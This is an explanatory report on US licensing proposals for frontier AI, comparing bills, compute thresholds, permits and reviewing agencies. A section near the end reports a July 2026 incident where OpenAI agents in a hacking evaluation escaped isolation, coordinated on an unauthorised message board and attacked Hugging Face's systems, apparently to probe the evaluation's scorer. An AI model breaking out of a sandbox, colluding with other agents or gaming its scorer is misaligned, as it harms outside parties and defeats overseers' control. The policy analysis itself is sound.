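# Licensing proposals that would make frontier AI developers show safety before training or deployment

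## What licensing an AI model means and who proposed it

A licensing scheme for frontier AI is a law that bars companies from training or releasing the most capable AI models until a public authority gives permission. In 2023 and 2024, American senators, AI executives, academics and one small advocacy group proposed such schemes, but Congress enacted none. The proposals differ on which models need permission, who reviews the application and what the developer has to show. At least one bill that people call a licensing bill would not, strictly speaking, create a licence.

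A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model at or near the highest capability of its time. Developers train one by running a computation for weeks or months on thousands of specialised chips. Training sets the model's weights, the numbers that determine what it does. Anyone who has the weights can run and alter the model. Deployment means making a model available outside the company that built it. The company may sell access over the internet or publish the weights for anyone to download, which makes the model open-weight. Use by the company's own staff is called internal deployment. A licensing scheme can require developers to get permission before training, before deployment, or both.

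### One release under different rules

Suppose a developer has finished training a model and wants to start selling access to it in June.

If the only safeguard is a voluntary safety framework, a company's own policy on how it tests models and when it would hold one back, the government can do very little about June. OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, worked this way in 2023. In *Questions for the Record*, its chief executive, Sam Altman (2023), told senators about an internal safety board that looked more closely at models likely to be much more capable than earlier ones. For some risks, OpenAI set a numerical threshold, such as the share of outputs in a risky category that the model had to refuse. For others, its staff judged whether their understanding of the risk was stable enough to go ahead. OpenAI wrote and applied these criteria itself and was free to change them.

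Registration requires developers to tell an authority that a model or company exists and, for a model, who made it. Officials can fine a developer that fails to register, but they cannot stop the sale. Notification requires developers to report a particular event, such as the start of a training run or a planned release. This gives officials time to ask questions before the release goes ahead. President Biden's executive order of October 2023 included a notification requirement. Cole Salvador, in *Certified Safe* (2024), a report that adapts aircraft certification to AI, pointed out that no model at the time was large enough to trigger it. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

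In an audit, an outside examiner checks the developer's work against a standard and reports the findings. A bad report may embarrass the company or help someone sue it, but the company can still lawfully release the model unless another rule attaches a consequence to failing the audit.

Under a licensing or permit system (the proposals use both words), a developer may not sell access to its model until the authority approves. The authority can attach conditions, such as limiting use to vetted customers, and can later revoke the licence. It can act before anyone is harmed. *Certified Safe* uses the term "approval regulation" for the strict version, in which a firm may not sell a product, or sometimes even develop it, until a regulator approves it based on experiments showing that it is safe.

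The U.S. Senate's *Preserving American Dominance in Artificial Intelligence Act of 2024* (S. 5616), the only one of these proposals to become a bill in Congress, would create a veto, an arrangement between notification and a licence. A developer would have to test its model, notify a new Under Secretary of Commerce and submit the results. The Under Secretary could then review the model and prohibit its deployment, but would not have to review it. The bill does not expressly make the developer wait during a review, although the Secretary of Commerce could set timelines by regulation. If the Under Secretary did nothing, the developer could release the model. A shortage of staff would therefore delay models under a licence but let them through under a veto.

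The debate also leaves unclear whether a licence would apply to a company or to a product. In written answers, Altman compared AI licensing to the rules for air travel, power generation, drug manufacturing and banking. A bank's licence depends on whether the firm is sound and well run, whereas drugs are approved individually. A regulator that checks only an AI developer's procedures could miss a dangerous model, because even a developer with excellent procedures can produce one.

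### The burden of proof

The burden of proof determines who loses when the evidence does not settle the question, which will often happen with AI models. Suppose a developer asks volunteers with no training in biology to plan a dangerous experiment, half with the model's help and half with a search engine. The volunteers with the model do slightly better, but there are so few of them that the difference could be chance. If the government has to prove the model is dangerous, this result is not enough to keep it off the market, but if the developer has to prove it is safe, the same result means running a bigger study before the model can be sold.

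The case for putting the burden on the developer is partly practical, because the developer has the model, the training records and the engineers, and the government has access to them only if the developer grants it. *Certified Safe* also argues that a developer left to itself will test too little, because the population at large bears the risks of a large failure while the rewards of success go mostly to developers and their customers.

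Nobody can prove that a system able to answer questions on any subject will never do serious harm, so a regulator who insisted on such proof would approve nothing. Much therefore depends on how much proof the law requires. A statute that puts the burden of proof on the developer can require anything from a formality to the impossible. Shifting the burden also leaves the regulator just as likely to misjudge a model, but the typical mistake becomes holding up a useful and harmless model in review instead of allowing a dangerous one onto the market.

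A developer might meet its burden of proof with a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. The practice comes from industries such as nuclear power and offshore oil. Britain required oil platform operators to write safety cases after the Piper Alpha fire killed 167 people in 1988.

For the June release, the main claim might be that selling access to this model will not noticeably help anyone build a biological weapon. The developer could argue that the model lacks the necessary knowledge, and attach test results. Or it could concede that the model has the knowledge but argue that it refuses such requests and that staff monitor for attempts, and attach reports from people it hired to try to get past these safeguards. The reviewer can then challenge a specific step in the argument. Whether an argument holds can also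 depend on the stated use. If the developer decides to publish the weights instead, anyone can remove the refusals and nobody is monitoring, so the second argument fails, though the first may still hold.

### Drugs and aircraft

Drug approval is the precedent people cite most often. In 1937 an American firm, S.E. Massengill, sold a liquid form of the drug sulfanilamide after testing only its flavour, look and smell. The product contained a poison used as antifreeze, and more than 100 people died. *Certified Safe* recounts that Congress responded in 1938 by requiring firms to submit evidence of safety before selling a new drug, but gave the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) only 60 days to refuse. If the FDA did not respond in that time, the firm could sell the drug, much as in S. 5616. In 1962, after the thalidomide disaster, Congress required firms to prove effectiveness as well as safety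 and to wait for approval before selling. Today a firm runs laboratory studies, then several phases of trials on people, then submits all its results to FDA reviewers, who take six to ten months.

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) certifies an aircraft design, known as a type, and the manufacturer may then build and sell copies of it. The agency and the manufacturer work out together which ground and flight tests a new design needs. This approach has some appeal for AI, which has no settled list of tests yet. Salvador cites a record of two deaths in American commercial aviation between 2010 and the time he wrote, on more than ten million flights a year. That count excludes the two Boeing 737 MAX crashes in Indonesia and Ethiopia, which killed 346 people aboard a type the FAA had certified. The analogy is also imperfect because engineers can calculate the load at which a wing will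 break, and no comparable calculation exists for an AI model.

### The proposals, from testimony to bill

On 16 May 2023, a subcommittee of the Senate Judiciary Committee heard three witnesses on AI, and Senator Kennedy asked each of them for two or three reforms. According to the U.S. Senate's *Senate Hearing 118-037*, Altman first proposed a new agency that would license "any effort above a certain scale of capabilities" and could take the licence away. He also proposed audits by independent experts and tests that a model would have to pass before deployment, including one for whether it could copy itself and escape onto other computers. When Senator Graham asked whether such an agency should be able to put a company out of business, Altman agreed that it clearly should.

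The other witnesses disagreed. Gary Marcus, an AI researcher, asked for a safety review like the FDA's before a product reached 100 million people, and for an agency that could recall products afterwards. Christina Montgomery of IBM wanted Congress to regulate particular uses of AI, such as in elections, and to rely on existing agencies. Senator Coons objected that those agencies lacked the money and legal powers, and she conceded the point. Her position was still the real alternative to licensing. Licensing a model's development or release is the wrong control if the danger lies in how people use it, but rules about uses come too late if the danger lies in what the model can do in anyone's hands.

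Senator Hirono said she could not imagine a licensing scheme for something so vast. Altman replied that he meant systems far more powerful than the models of 2023, and that these might take a long time to arrive. According to the law firm Pillsbury, Senators Durbin, Graham, Welch and Booker supported the idea of an agency at the hearing. In his written answers of 22 June, Altman again backed registration, disclosure and licensing for future models. He left open how to define those models and how to spare smaller firms, which are still difficult questions.

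Microsoft followed on 25 May 2023 with the policy blueprint *Governing AI*, which called for a new regulator to license highly capable models and the data centres that run them. Developers would give advance notice of large training runs, assess the risks, and have internal and outside experts test the model before release. Microsoft was by then OpenAI's largest investor, so its endorsement and OpenAI's can't be treated as independent.

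*Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung, Barnhart et al., 2023), published in July 2023, was the first academic treatment of the idea. Its 24 authors came from universities, think tanks and companies, including OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft, and they noted that being listed did not mean endorsing every claim. They argued that frontier models are hard to regulate because dangerous capabilities can appear without warning and go unnoticed, developers cannot reliably prevent misuse once a model is in wide use, and models spread quickly, which lets people get around the safeguards. All three reasons favour acting early, since a model may already be in wide use by the time a regulator sees harm.

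Even so, the paper is more tentative than its reputation suggests. It firmly recommends bodies to set safety standards, registration and reporting to keep regulators informed, and some way to make developers comply. Anderljung and colleagues listed several ways to do this, including licensing the deployment "and potentially the development" of frontier models, and a supervisory authority that finds and punishes violations after the fact. They thought voluntary certification would probably not be enough, and they warned against both overregulating and moving too slowly.

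On 7 September 2023 Senators Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, and Josh Hawley, a Republican, published their Bipartisan Framework for U.S. AI Act, a short outline rather than a bill. In the text from Blumenthal's office, companies would register with an independent oversight body if they develop sophisticated general-purpose models, such as GPT-4, or models for high-risk situations, such as facial recognition. To get a licence, they would have to maintain programmes for risk management, testing before deployment, data governance and incident reporting.

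The senators' proposal resembles a bank's licence more than a drug approval, because its conditions concern the developer's procedures. It does not specify whether the developer would need the licence before training or only before release. It would also cover more models than Altman's proposal, since he had excluded that year's models and the senators named one of them. Inside Privacy (2023), a law-firm blog that dates the announcement to 8 September, reported that Blumenthal hoped to have a detailed legislative proposal by the end of the year. The two senators introduced no licensing bill in 2023.

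On 11 March 2024 the Center for AI Policy, a Washington non-profit, posted a full statutory text on its website, the *Responsible Advanced AI Act* (2024), or RAAIA. The text was a companion to one part of a 284-page plan by the company Gladstone AI, and the center formally launched it on 9 April. According to the Center for AI Policy's *Release* (2024), the draft would put permits, monitoring of AI hardware, civil and criminal liability, whistleblower protection and emergency powers under a new federal agency. The permits would apply to both training and deployment. RAAIA was a model bill, which outsiders write in the hope that legislators will copy it, and the Center for AI Policy's *Model Legislation* (2024) page invited congressional offices to use all or part of it. No member of Congress had sponsored it when it was released.

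A week later, on 16 April 2024, Senators Romney, Reed, Moran and King wrote to the four colleagues leading the Senate's work on AI. Their proposal was much narrower than RAAIA and dealt only with the danger that AI might help someone carry out a biological, chemical, nuclear or cyber attack. Developers would notify an oversight body before training a frontier model and would need a licence to deploy it.

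*Certified Safe* came out in August 2024, when the senators' proposal existed only as a letter. It sets out procedure in more detail than the other schemes. A developer would need a training authorisation before starting a large run. During training, the regulator would draw up requirements for that model and the developer would plan an experiment to test each one. Release would depend on the results. Salvador requires authorisation before training partly because a spy could steal a model's weights as soon as they exist, even if the company never sells access. He acknowledges weak points, including that nobody yet has a complete list of requirements or reliable experiments to test them.

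The senators introduced their proposal as a U.S. Senate bill, S. 5616, on 19 December 2024, with Senator Hassan as a fifth sponsor. The bill replaced the licence in their letter with a veto for the Under Secretary. It would also have required developers to follow testing and cybersecurity standards during development, but they would not have needed permission to train a model. The Senate sent the bill to the Commerce Committee, and it lapsed when that Congress ended on 3 January 2025.

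The 2023 support for licensing did not last either. In August 2024 Salvador still listed Altman among the public backers of approval regulation, along with Dario Amodei of the AI company Anthropic and Jason Matheny of the research organisation RAND. But when Altman testified to the Senate again on 8 May 2025, this time before the Commerce Committee, he said that prior government approval of models would be "disastrous" (Tech Brew, 2025). He still wanted "sensible regulation" that did not slow the industry down, according to Fortune (2025). Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, testified beside him, and Lima-Strong (2025) wrote in *Transcript* that the witnesses' common message was to ask for a hands-off approach.

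The Center for AI Policy published a revised model bill, the Responsible Artificial Intelligence Act, in 2025 and then ran out of money. In its last newsletter, *AI Policy Weekly #77*, Jakub Kraus announced that the group was closing after two years of advocacy, though he left open the possibility of new donors reviving it.

| Proposal | Author | Date | Legal form | Stage at which the developer needs permission |
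|---|---|---|---|---|
| Senate testimony and written answers | Altman | 16 May and 22 June 2023 | Testimony | Deployment; training unclear |
| *Governing AI* | Microsoft | 25 May 2023 | Company policy paper | Deployment, with notice of large training runs |
| *Frontier AI Regulation* | Anderljung and colleagues | July 2023 | Academic white paper | Deployment, "potentially" training (one option among several) |
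| Bipartisan Framework | Senators Blumenthal and Hawley | 7 September 2023 | Outline | Not stated |
| RAAIA | Center for AI Policy | 9 April 2024 | Model bill without a sponsor | Both |
| Letter to Senate colleagues | Senators Romney, Reed, Moran and King | 16 April 2024 | Letter | Deployment, with notice before training |
| *Certified Safe* | Cole Salvador | August 2024 | Research report | Both |
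| S. 5616 | The same four senators and Senator Hassan | 19 December 2024 | Bill, lapsed in committee | Deployment only, by veto |

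## Which models would need a licence, and at what stage

A law that requires permission before training has to identify the models it covers before they exist. Nobody can test a model at that stage, and developers often cannot predict what it will be able to do. Most of the proposals therefore decide coverage by training compute, the amount of arithmetic used to train a model, because developers have to plan and pay for it in advance. Much of the argument over coverage is about how well compute indicates danger.

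### Counting the arithmetic

The usual unit of training compute is the FLOP, or floating-point operation, which is a single addition or multiplication. There are two common ways to estimate how many FLOPs a training run takes.

One way to estimate the compute used to train a language model is from the number of weights in the model and the amount of text it learns from. The text is split into tokens, each a word or part of a word. For every token, training takes about six operations per weight, two to make a prediction and about four to work out how to correct the weight. Total compute is therefore roughly 6 × the number of weights × the number of tokens. Training a model with a trillion weights on 17 trillion tokens would take 6 × 10^12 × 1.7 × 10^13, or about 10^26 operations (a 1 followed by 26 zeros).

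The other method multiplies the number of chips by their top speed, the running time and the share of top speed they reach in practice. S. 5616, the U.S. Senate bill, would have made owners report any data centre able to perform 10^20 operations a second, which takes about 100,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips. At top speed, such a centre would perform 10^26 operations in a million seconds, or just under 12 days. At 40% of top speed, which is more realistic, it would need about a month. An inspector who knows what hardware a developer has can use this method to check the figure the developer reports.

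The total also depends on which training counts. RAAIA counts a system's "final training run", while S. 5616 counts the total compute used to train the model. The difference matters because developers usually fine-tune a model after the main run, which means training it further on a smaller set of examples. California's 2025 frontier AI law, known as SB 53 or TFAIA, expressly counts fine-tuning and other later changes, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *TFAIA RAISE Act Comparison Chart* (2025).

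The version of New York's RAISE Act that the Future of Privacy Forum compared used the same compute limit and added a clause on distillation, in which a developer trains a small model on the outputs of a large one. The small model gains some of the large one's ability with a fraction of the compute. Anderljung and colleagues give an early example from March 2023, when Stanford researchers spent less than $600 fine-tuning a Meta model on samples from an OpenAI model to try to recreate ChatGPT. Later research suggested that this method does not match the larger model's capabilities.

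### What each proposal would cover

The Blumenthal–Hawley framework sets no numerical threshold for either of its categories, sophisticated general-purpose models and models for high-risk situations. A compute threshold would miss a high-risk system such as facial recognition, which takes very little compute to train and raises concern because of how the police or an employer might use it. The scope of the general-purpose category depends on what "sophisticated" means, which the senators did not define. If it means as capable as GPT-4, the model they named, the category will grow every year as more developers reach that level. If it means close to the best models of the day, GPT-4 will soon no longer qualify.

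RAAIA is much more detailed. Zvi Mowshowitz's section-by-section review of the bill, *RTFB* (thezvi, 2024), quotes its definitions. A system whose final training run used less than 10^24 FLOP starts out as "low-concern", and its developer has no duties at that tier. A system at or above 10^24 FLOP starts out as "medium-concern", a tier for systems with a small chance of acquiring a capability that could pose a major security risk. Its developer must register a training plan that states who is training the system, where, for what purpose and with what maximum compute. The developer must also test the system every month and report the results. If the system reaches 80% on any of the benchmarks (standard tests) listed in the bill, it becomes "high-concern" and the developer must stop training.

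The high-concern tier, the one that requires permits, has no compute limit of its own. It covers systems with at least one capability that could pose a major security risk, and also systems "at or very near the frontier of AI development", on the ground that nobody fully understands the threats they pose. Developers therefore have to start testing once a model passes a compute limit, but they need a permit only if its capabilities put it in this tier. One advantage over a single cut-off is that the developer of a mid-sized model that turns out to be harmless never has to apply.

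The 80% rule is the weak point. Anderljung and colleagues describe abilities, from modular arithmetic to answering questions in Farsi, that improved quite suddenly as models grew, although researchers dispute how common such jumps are. A monthly test could therefore find a model already well past the threshold. Fixed benchmarks also become outdated quickly. *Certified Safe* cites MMLU, a widely used multiple-choice test on which guessing scores 25%. GPT-2-XL, trained before 2020, scored 32.4%, and by 2024 Google's Gemini Ultra scored 90%. Once every new model passes 80% on a test like that, the regulator can no longer use it to identify the dangerous ones. RAAIA did require its new agency to review the high-concern thresholds every year and fix any that were inadequate. thezvi objected that the agency would not have to relax a threshold that had become unnecessary.

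RAAIA would have created an "extremely high-concern" class above high concern, but left the agency to define it. The agency would have had 12 months from enactment to write the definition and 30 months to write the deployment rules. It would have had to consider factors including whether there is a mathematical proof that the system is "robustly aligned" (that it reliably does what its developers intend) and whether the system is inherently unable to help with weapons of mass destruction. thezvi thought no system in the class could meet such conditions with current methods. If so, the class would have amounted to a ban, with the agency deciding later which systems it covered.

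RAAIA has a fast track for specialised systems, which uses a form of less than two pages. The bill's examples include self-driving cars, weather forecasting, fraud detection, search engines and image generators. A grandfather clause covers systems that already exist.

S. 5616 covers a model if training took more than 10^26 operations, users in the United States can access it, and it is either a broadly capable general-purpose model or one designed to produce outputs relating to biology, chemistry, radioactive materials, nuclear development or cyber capabilities. The Secretary of Commerce would recommend any changes to this definition at least every two years, but Congress would have to enact them.

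The clause on specialised models in S. 5616 covers less than its wording suggests, because the bill applies the same threshold of 10^26 operations to every model. President Biden's executive order set a separate limit of 10^23 operations for models trained mainly on biological sequence data, because a biology model may be dangerous at a far smaller size than a chatbot. Under S. 5616, a developer could have trained a biology model with several hundred times the compute in Biden's limit without having any obligation to the Under Secretary.

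The two academic schemes are vaguer. *Certified Safe* would cover any model that a developer plans to train with more than "some large threshold" of compute, but gives no figure. Anderljung and colleagues define a frontier model as a highly capable general-purpose model that *could* have dangerous capabilities. They acknowledge that this definition is too imprecise for a statute and also circular, because someone has to assess how dangerous a model might be before deciding whether the rules on assessing danger apply to it. Some of the 24 authors preferred to define frontier development as work aimed at new and broad capabilities, which a regulator could identify by checking whether a model uses more training compute than any already deployed. As a first approximation, the paper suggests covering models trained with a very large amount of compute, and a footnote mentions 10^26 FLOP, perhaps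 more than any model had used by July 2023.

In *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, Belfield (2024) makes the fullest case for using compute to decide which models need a licence. The amount of compute can be known before training, whereas developers often discover a model's capabilities only after training or even deployment, when someone may already have stolen it or used it to do harm. Belfield grants that regulating according to capabilities and risks would be more direct. Using more compute also costs more, so the firms above a compute threshold tend to be those that can most easily afford to comply.

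### GPT-4 and Grok-3

Two real models show how much the schemes differ. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI models, estimates that OpenAI used about 2 × 10^25 FLOP to train GPT-4, released in March 2023, and that Elon Musk's company xAI used about 4.6 × 10^26 for Grok-3, released in February 2025. These are outside estimates, but only a large error would change the result, because GPT-4 is at a fifth of S. 5616's limit and Grok-3 is at more than four times the limit. The last two rows of the table are invented examples that show how the schemes would treat specialised systems.

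| Model | Training compute (FLOP) | Blumenthal–Hawley | RAAIA | S. 5616 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 2 × 10^25 | Licence | At least medium concern; permits if near the frontier or dangerous | Not covered |
| Grok-3 | 4.6 × 10^26 | Licence | High concern; permits | Covered |
| Biology model | 5 × 10^24 | Licence only if its use is high-risk | Medium concern; permits if dangerous | Not covered |
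| Facial recognition system | 10^21 | Licence | Low concern | Not covered |

Under RAAIA, whether a developer needed permits to train a model like GPT-4 would have depended on the date. GPT-4 was the most capable model available when it came out, so a developer training it under the bill would have needed permits. A developer training an identical model in 2025 would have been well behind the frontier and would have needed permits only if a test showed a dangerous capability. GPT-4 itself would have come under the grandfather clause. S. 5616 would not have covered GPT-4 on any date.

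### Objections to compute limits

The most common complaint is that compute limits go out of date. *Certified Safe* reports that the compute used in training had grown more than fourfold a year since 2017, and that algorithms had improved about as fast. If a given capability takes a quarter as much compute each year, one that needs 10^26 operations today will need about 6 × 10^24 in two years, which is far below S. 5616's limit but still above RAAIA's. The largest runs also keep growing, and Belfield thinks a run of 2 × 10^29 operations, 10,000 times GPT-4's, is possible by 2030. A fixed limit would catch more and more ordinary models and miss efficient ones that are as dangerous as those Congress meant to cover.

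Belfield replies that governments intend to raise the limit over time, so that it affects only a handful of companies, each training a frontier model once or twice a year. Raising the limit would keep ordinary models exempt, but more of the efficient ones would escape licensing too. Whether that matters depends on what the limit is for. If the regulator mainly wants to see new capabilities when they first appear, it should look at the largest training runs, where they usually appear first. But if the concern is one particular ability, such as guiding an amateur through making a pathogen, the tenth developer to reach it matters as much as the first and may well be training below the limit.

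RAAIA comes closer to solving this problem because it combines a low compute threshold with a capability test. However, many more developers would have to register and test their models. thezvi, who supported most of the bill's aims, thought the 10^24 threshold was too low. *Certified Safe* lists the possible inadequacy of a compute threshold as one of the five main challenges for its own scheme, and recommends research on better ways to filter out safe models.

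Anderljung and colleagues deliberately leave out narrow models, even dangerous ones. Someone who builds a model to find the most toxic compounds knows what it is for, so existing law can hold that person liable more easily, and more targeted rules can deal with the rest. This works for models whose abilities are narrow. RAAIA's fast-track list includes economic forecasting, but Jules Robins, one of the few people to read RAAIA in full when thezvi asked for readers, was worried about models that are narrow only in purpose. He pointed out that the best way to predict supply and demand might be to forecast events across the whole world, and a model that learned to do that would have learned a great deal besides economics.

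thezvi was not sure that a narrow purpose would win a developer much of a discount under the bill, but agreed that the loophole needed watching. He also proposed what seems the right fix, which is to decide who gets the fast track by what a system is able to do rather than what its developer means to use it for. The difficulty is that a fast track is useful only if the regulator can grant it without a full assessment of the system's abilities.

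Robins also raised distributed training, in which a developer spreads a run over many ordinary computers in different places instead of using one large data centre. This does not reduce the number of operations, so a model trained with 10^26 of them would still be above S. 5616's limit, but the government might not find out. S. 5616's reporting duty applies to physically co-located machines, so a developer using many smaller sites would not have to report any of them. thezvi expected distributed training to be too inefficient for truly dangerous models for some time. Belfield conceded that advances in distributed training would make his proposals "much less motivating", as would big improvements in algorithms or an end to the gains from scale.

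### Revenue and spending

A law could also use tests other than compute. *Beyond FLOPs* (2026), a legal paper, lists revenue, number of users, benchmark scores, how people use the model and number of parameters (weights). Later American laws and bills have mostly kept the 10^26 limit and added a test of the company's size. The version of the RAISE Act in the Future of Privacy Forum's comparison applied to developers that had spent more than $100 million in total on compute for frontier models. SB 53 places its heaviest duties only on developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue.

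The FRONTIER Act, a 2026 bill in the U.S. House of Representatives, goes furthest in this direction. According to *Congress moves at tech pace*, a commentary on the bill, any developer that trains a model with more than 10^26 operations has to publish transparency reports and report incidents. A "large" developer, with $50 million in revenue and $1 billion in AI development spending over 36 months, also has to register, publish a safety framework and undergo an annual independent audit. A "very large" developer, with $5 billion in revenue and $10 billion in AI development spending over the same period, also has to retain an outside verification organisation for continuous assessment. The commentary puts roughly five companies in this top tier. The Office of Rep. Trahan's *FRONTIER Act Section by Section* (2026) confirms that developers in each tier also have to meet the requirements of the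 tiers below.

A threshold based on a company's revenue or spending protects small firms, and accountants can check it. It suits duties that fall on a company, such as keeping a safety framework or paying for an audit. It would suit a model licence less well, because a model's danger does not depend on its owner's revenue. This mismatch has not caused much trouble, because none of these laws and bills makes a developer get a licence for its model. But a licensing bill that used a revenue threshold would exempt a start-up with one very dangerous model and few sales. Spending is the safer measure, because a company has to spend heavily to train a frontier model whether or not it has any customers yet.

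### Four permits

Once a system counts as high-concern, RAAIA requires four separate permits. thezvi sets out what each one covers.

A hardware permit covers a specific collection of chips, and a developer must apply again to expand or substantially change the collection. A training permit covers one system, and the developer needs a new permit to add features not listed in the original application. A third permit covers possession of a particular set of weights. A deployment permit covers the final version of a model and a specified set of users, and the developer must reapply if it substantially changes either.

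This gives the agency four chances to intervene, each with different dangers. The closest precedent for a possession permit is probably the Federal Select Agent Program, which Anderljung and colleagues describe. Anyone who possesses, uses or transfers certain dangerous germs and toxins generally has to register with the US government, follow handling rules, go through security checks and submit to inspections, whether or not they sell a product.

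The permits would also interfere with routine work. Developers constantly revise their models and add features, and the bill does not make clear what a "feature" is. thezvi saw the reason for each permit but feared that companies would be "applying for a bunch of permits in the course of doing ordinary business". How well the permits worked would depend on whether the agency approved trivial changes quickly while still examining serious ones closely.

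### Whether to license training

Most of the proposals require permission for release, but they differ on whether training should require it too. Anderljung and colleagues give several reasons why a deployment licence alone may not be enough. A thief can steal a model, or a careless employee can leak it, before its developer deploys it. Developers also use models internally and give them to paid testers well before a wide release, so it is hard to say when deployment begins. Some developers may never release a model and instead sell the intellectual property they create with it. Anderljung and colleagues add that a regulator with power over development would learn about new models earlier.

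The paper compares a licence for developing AI to the US rules for experimental aircraft, which need a special certificate and fly under special restrictions even though they don't carry paying passengers. A development licence might require the company to secure its model weights and assess the risks before each new training run. The paper recommends such measures only for the highest-risk activities, and says that imposing them on the models of 2023 might have burdened developers more than the risk justified.

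A drawback of licensing before training is that there is no model to examine yet. The regulator has to decide from what the developer can offer, which is forecasts, results from smaller versions and a description of its precautions. A cautious regulator will refuse some runs that would have been harmless, and these might include research into making models safer, a loss that Anderljung and colleagues warn about.

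Developers could also avoid a training licence by training abroad, but they would still need a deployment licence to reach the country's customers. *Frontier AI Regulation* suggests this kind of rule as a promising way to stop companies leaving for places with laxer laws, since people are unlikely to relocate to use a different model. S. 5616's condition that American users can access the model works this way. For an American law in 2024, this was a real argument for regulating release, although it does nothing about a model that an American company trains in America and does not release.

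A developer waiting for a training permit has expensive chips sitting idle, but one that trains first and asks permission afterwards could lose much more if it is refused. *Certified Safe* put the cost of the most capable models of 2024 at over a hundred million dollars each and projected a billion-dollar training run by 2027. A regulator would be under great pressure to approve a finished model that had cost that much, and deciding before training would partly avoid this.

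### The developer's custody

S. 5616 would require a licence before a developer deploys a model, which the bill defines as releasing it, selling it or otherwise providing access to it "outside the custody of the developer", including by publishing the weights. Before then, the developer would only have to meet the testing and cybersecurity standards and report that it had done so, and the Under Secretary could not stop it from using the model internally.

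Even those duties may not apply to a model still in training. They fall on developers of a covered model, and the bill covers only models that users in the United States can access. A model in training has no users, unless the developer's own staff count. The sponsors evidently meant the duties to apply during development, since the bill says the testing standards concern that stage, but a developer could have argued otherwise.

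An incident in July 2026 tested the idea that harm begins when a model leaves the developer's custody. Between 11 and 13 July, agents run by OpenAI (AI models set up to carry out long tasks by themselves) broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that runs a website where developers share AI models and data. The agents, which included unreleased models, were taking part in an evaluation of hacking ability and should have been isolated from the outside world. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July. OpenAI did not find out until 20 July that its own agents had probably carried it out, and it published its *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* in August.

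METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, reported in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration...* (August 2026) that about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised board, and that about 700 of them joined the attack. It concluded that the agents seemed to be trying mainly to understand how the evaluation's scorer worked, not to steal the answers.

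This incident would not have counted as deployment under S. 5616, because OpenAI had not sold the unreleased models, published them or given an outsider access to them. They did damage on someone else's computers while still in OpenAI's custody, so the Under Secretary's veto would not have applied. It is not clear that the bill's cybersecurity standards would have helped either, since they were meant to keep thieves out. The testing standards are more promising, because they were to cover ways of reducing cyber risks during development, and an energetic Under Secretary might have used them to write rules on isolating agents.

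RAAIA would have required permits to train the models and to hold their weights, and the agency would have considered the developer's precautions against escape. That would have given officials a fairly poor chance of catching the mistake. OpenAI did not notice for a week that the isolation had failed, so its application would presumably have described the agents as isolated, and reviewers working from documents would have had little reason to disagree. An inspection of the test environment might have had a better chance of revealing the problem.

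The breach therefore supports the concern that unreleased models can cause harm more than it supports licensing development as the remedy. In 2023 that concern could be dismissed as speculation, but it no longer can. It is doubtful that a permit would have prevented this harm. The delay is also a problem for any scheme that relies on companies to report incidents, because OpenAI could not have promptly reported an incident it did not know about.

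Salvador anticipated part of the problem in *Certified Safe*, which lists unsanctioned deployment first among its five main challenges and gives internal deployment as the example. Outsiders notice when a company releases a model to the public without permission, but they can't tell when its engineers start using one. The blueprint from ARI (Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group) expressly includes internal deployment. Its scheme covers a few well-resourced developers that have trained, or begun to train, a model above 10^26 FLOP. If other measures fail to prevent a serious threat, the government could go to court to block development, internal deployment or outside use. This closes the gap in S. 5616's definition without requiring developers to ask permission, but the government still has to find out about the threat before it can go to court.

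### Introducing permission gradually

The proposals so far would have created their powers more or less at once. Belfield's paper, written in September 2024 and posted publicly in July 2025, proposes building up to a licence in stages. Companies would begin by notifying the government of planned frontier training runs. As models became more capable, companies would have to submit a risk assessment before each run, perhaps as a safety case for the run. Eventually a regulator would have to approve each run, as regulators already do for rocket launches and certain high-risk biological experiments.

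Other duties would tighten at the same time. Companies would first tell the government how they protect their models and later have to meet fixed security standards. RAND's security scale runs from SL1 to SL5. According to Belfield, no AI company had yet reached SL3, the level at which a company could probably stop criminal gangs or a disloyal employee. Data centres would first report large computing jobs and later face audits and possibly inspections. Developers would share their safety test results, then submit to independent tests, and finally need the regulator's authorisation to release a high-risk model. To make companies take part, the government could deny uncooperative ones the large concentrations of chips that frontier training requires.

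This order has practical advantages. A safety case for a training run would probably include the developer's plans for testing the model, so officials would have a reason to look at evaluations like the one that went wrong in July 2026. They would also read several years of notices and safety cases before they had to approve or refuse anything, so they could learn which predictions about new models tend to be right. The regulator in RAAIA would have to start ruling on applications with little of that experience.

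Belfield does not say what would move the scheme from one stage to the next, beyond rising capabilities and risks. Without a trigger in the law, each step would need a new political decision, and companies would have a strong incentive to argue that it was too early. Support can also weaken. Belfield's proposal built on notification duties that already existed in 2024, and the American one ended when President Biden's executive order was revoked.

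## Who would review the applications

President Trump could end the notification duties without Congress, but only Congress can abolish an agency it creates, so a licensing law that named the reviewing agency would be harder to undo. The agency might still struggle to find reviewers, because judging a frontier model takes people who understand how such models work, and most of them work for the companies that would be applying.

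### The reviewers in the 2023 and 2024 proposals

The Blumenthal–Hawley framework calls for an "independent oversight body". The outline from Senator Blumenthal's office does not specify who would lead it, its staff numbers or budget, or whether it would sit inside a department. The body could audit companies seeking licences. It would also keep a public database of models and incidents, and report on the economic effects of AI, including on employment. Strong conflict-of-interest rules for its staff would guard against regulatory capture, in which a regulator comes to serve the firms it regulates, and against people moving back and forth between the agency and the industry. The senators also suggested letting state attorneys general share in enforcement.

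RAAIA is far more detailed. It would create a Frontier Artificial Intelligence Systems Administration, led by an Administrator whom the President would appoint and the Senate would confirm. As thezvi describes the bill, the Administrator would appoint human officials called "AI Judges". A panel of three judges, chosen at random, would decide each application with help from private technical evaluators. A company that lost could appeal to a standing board and then to the courts.

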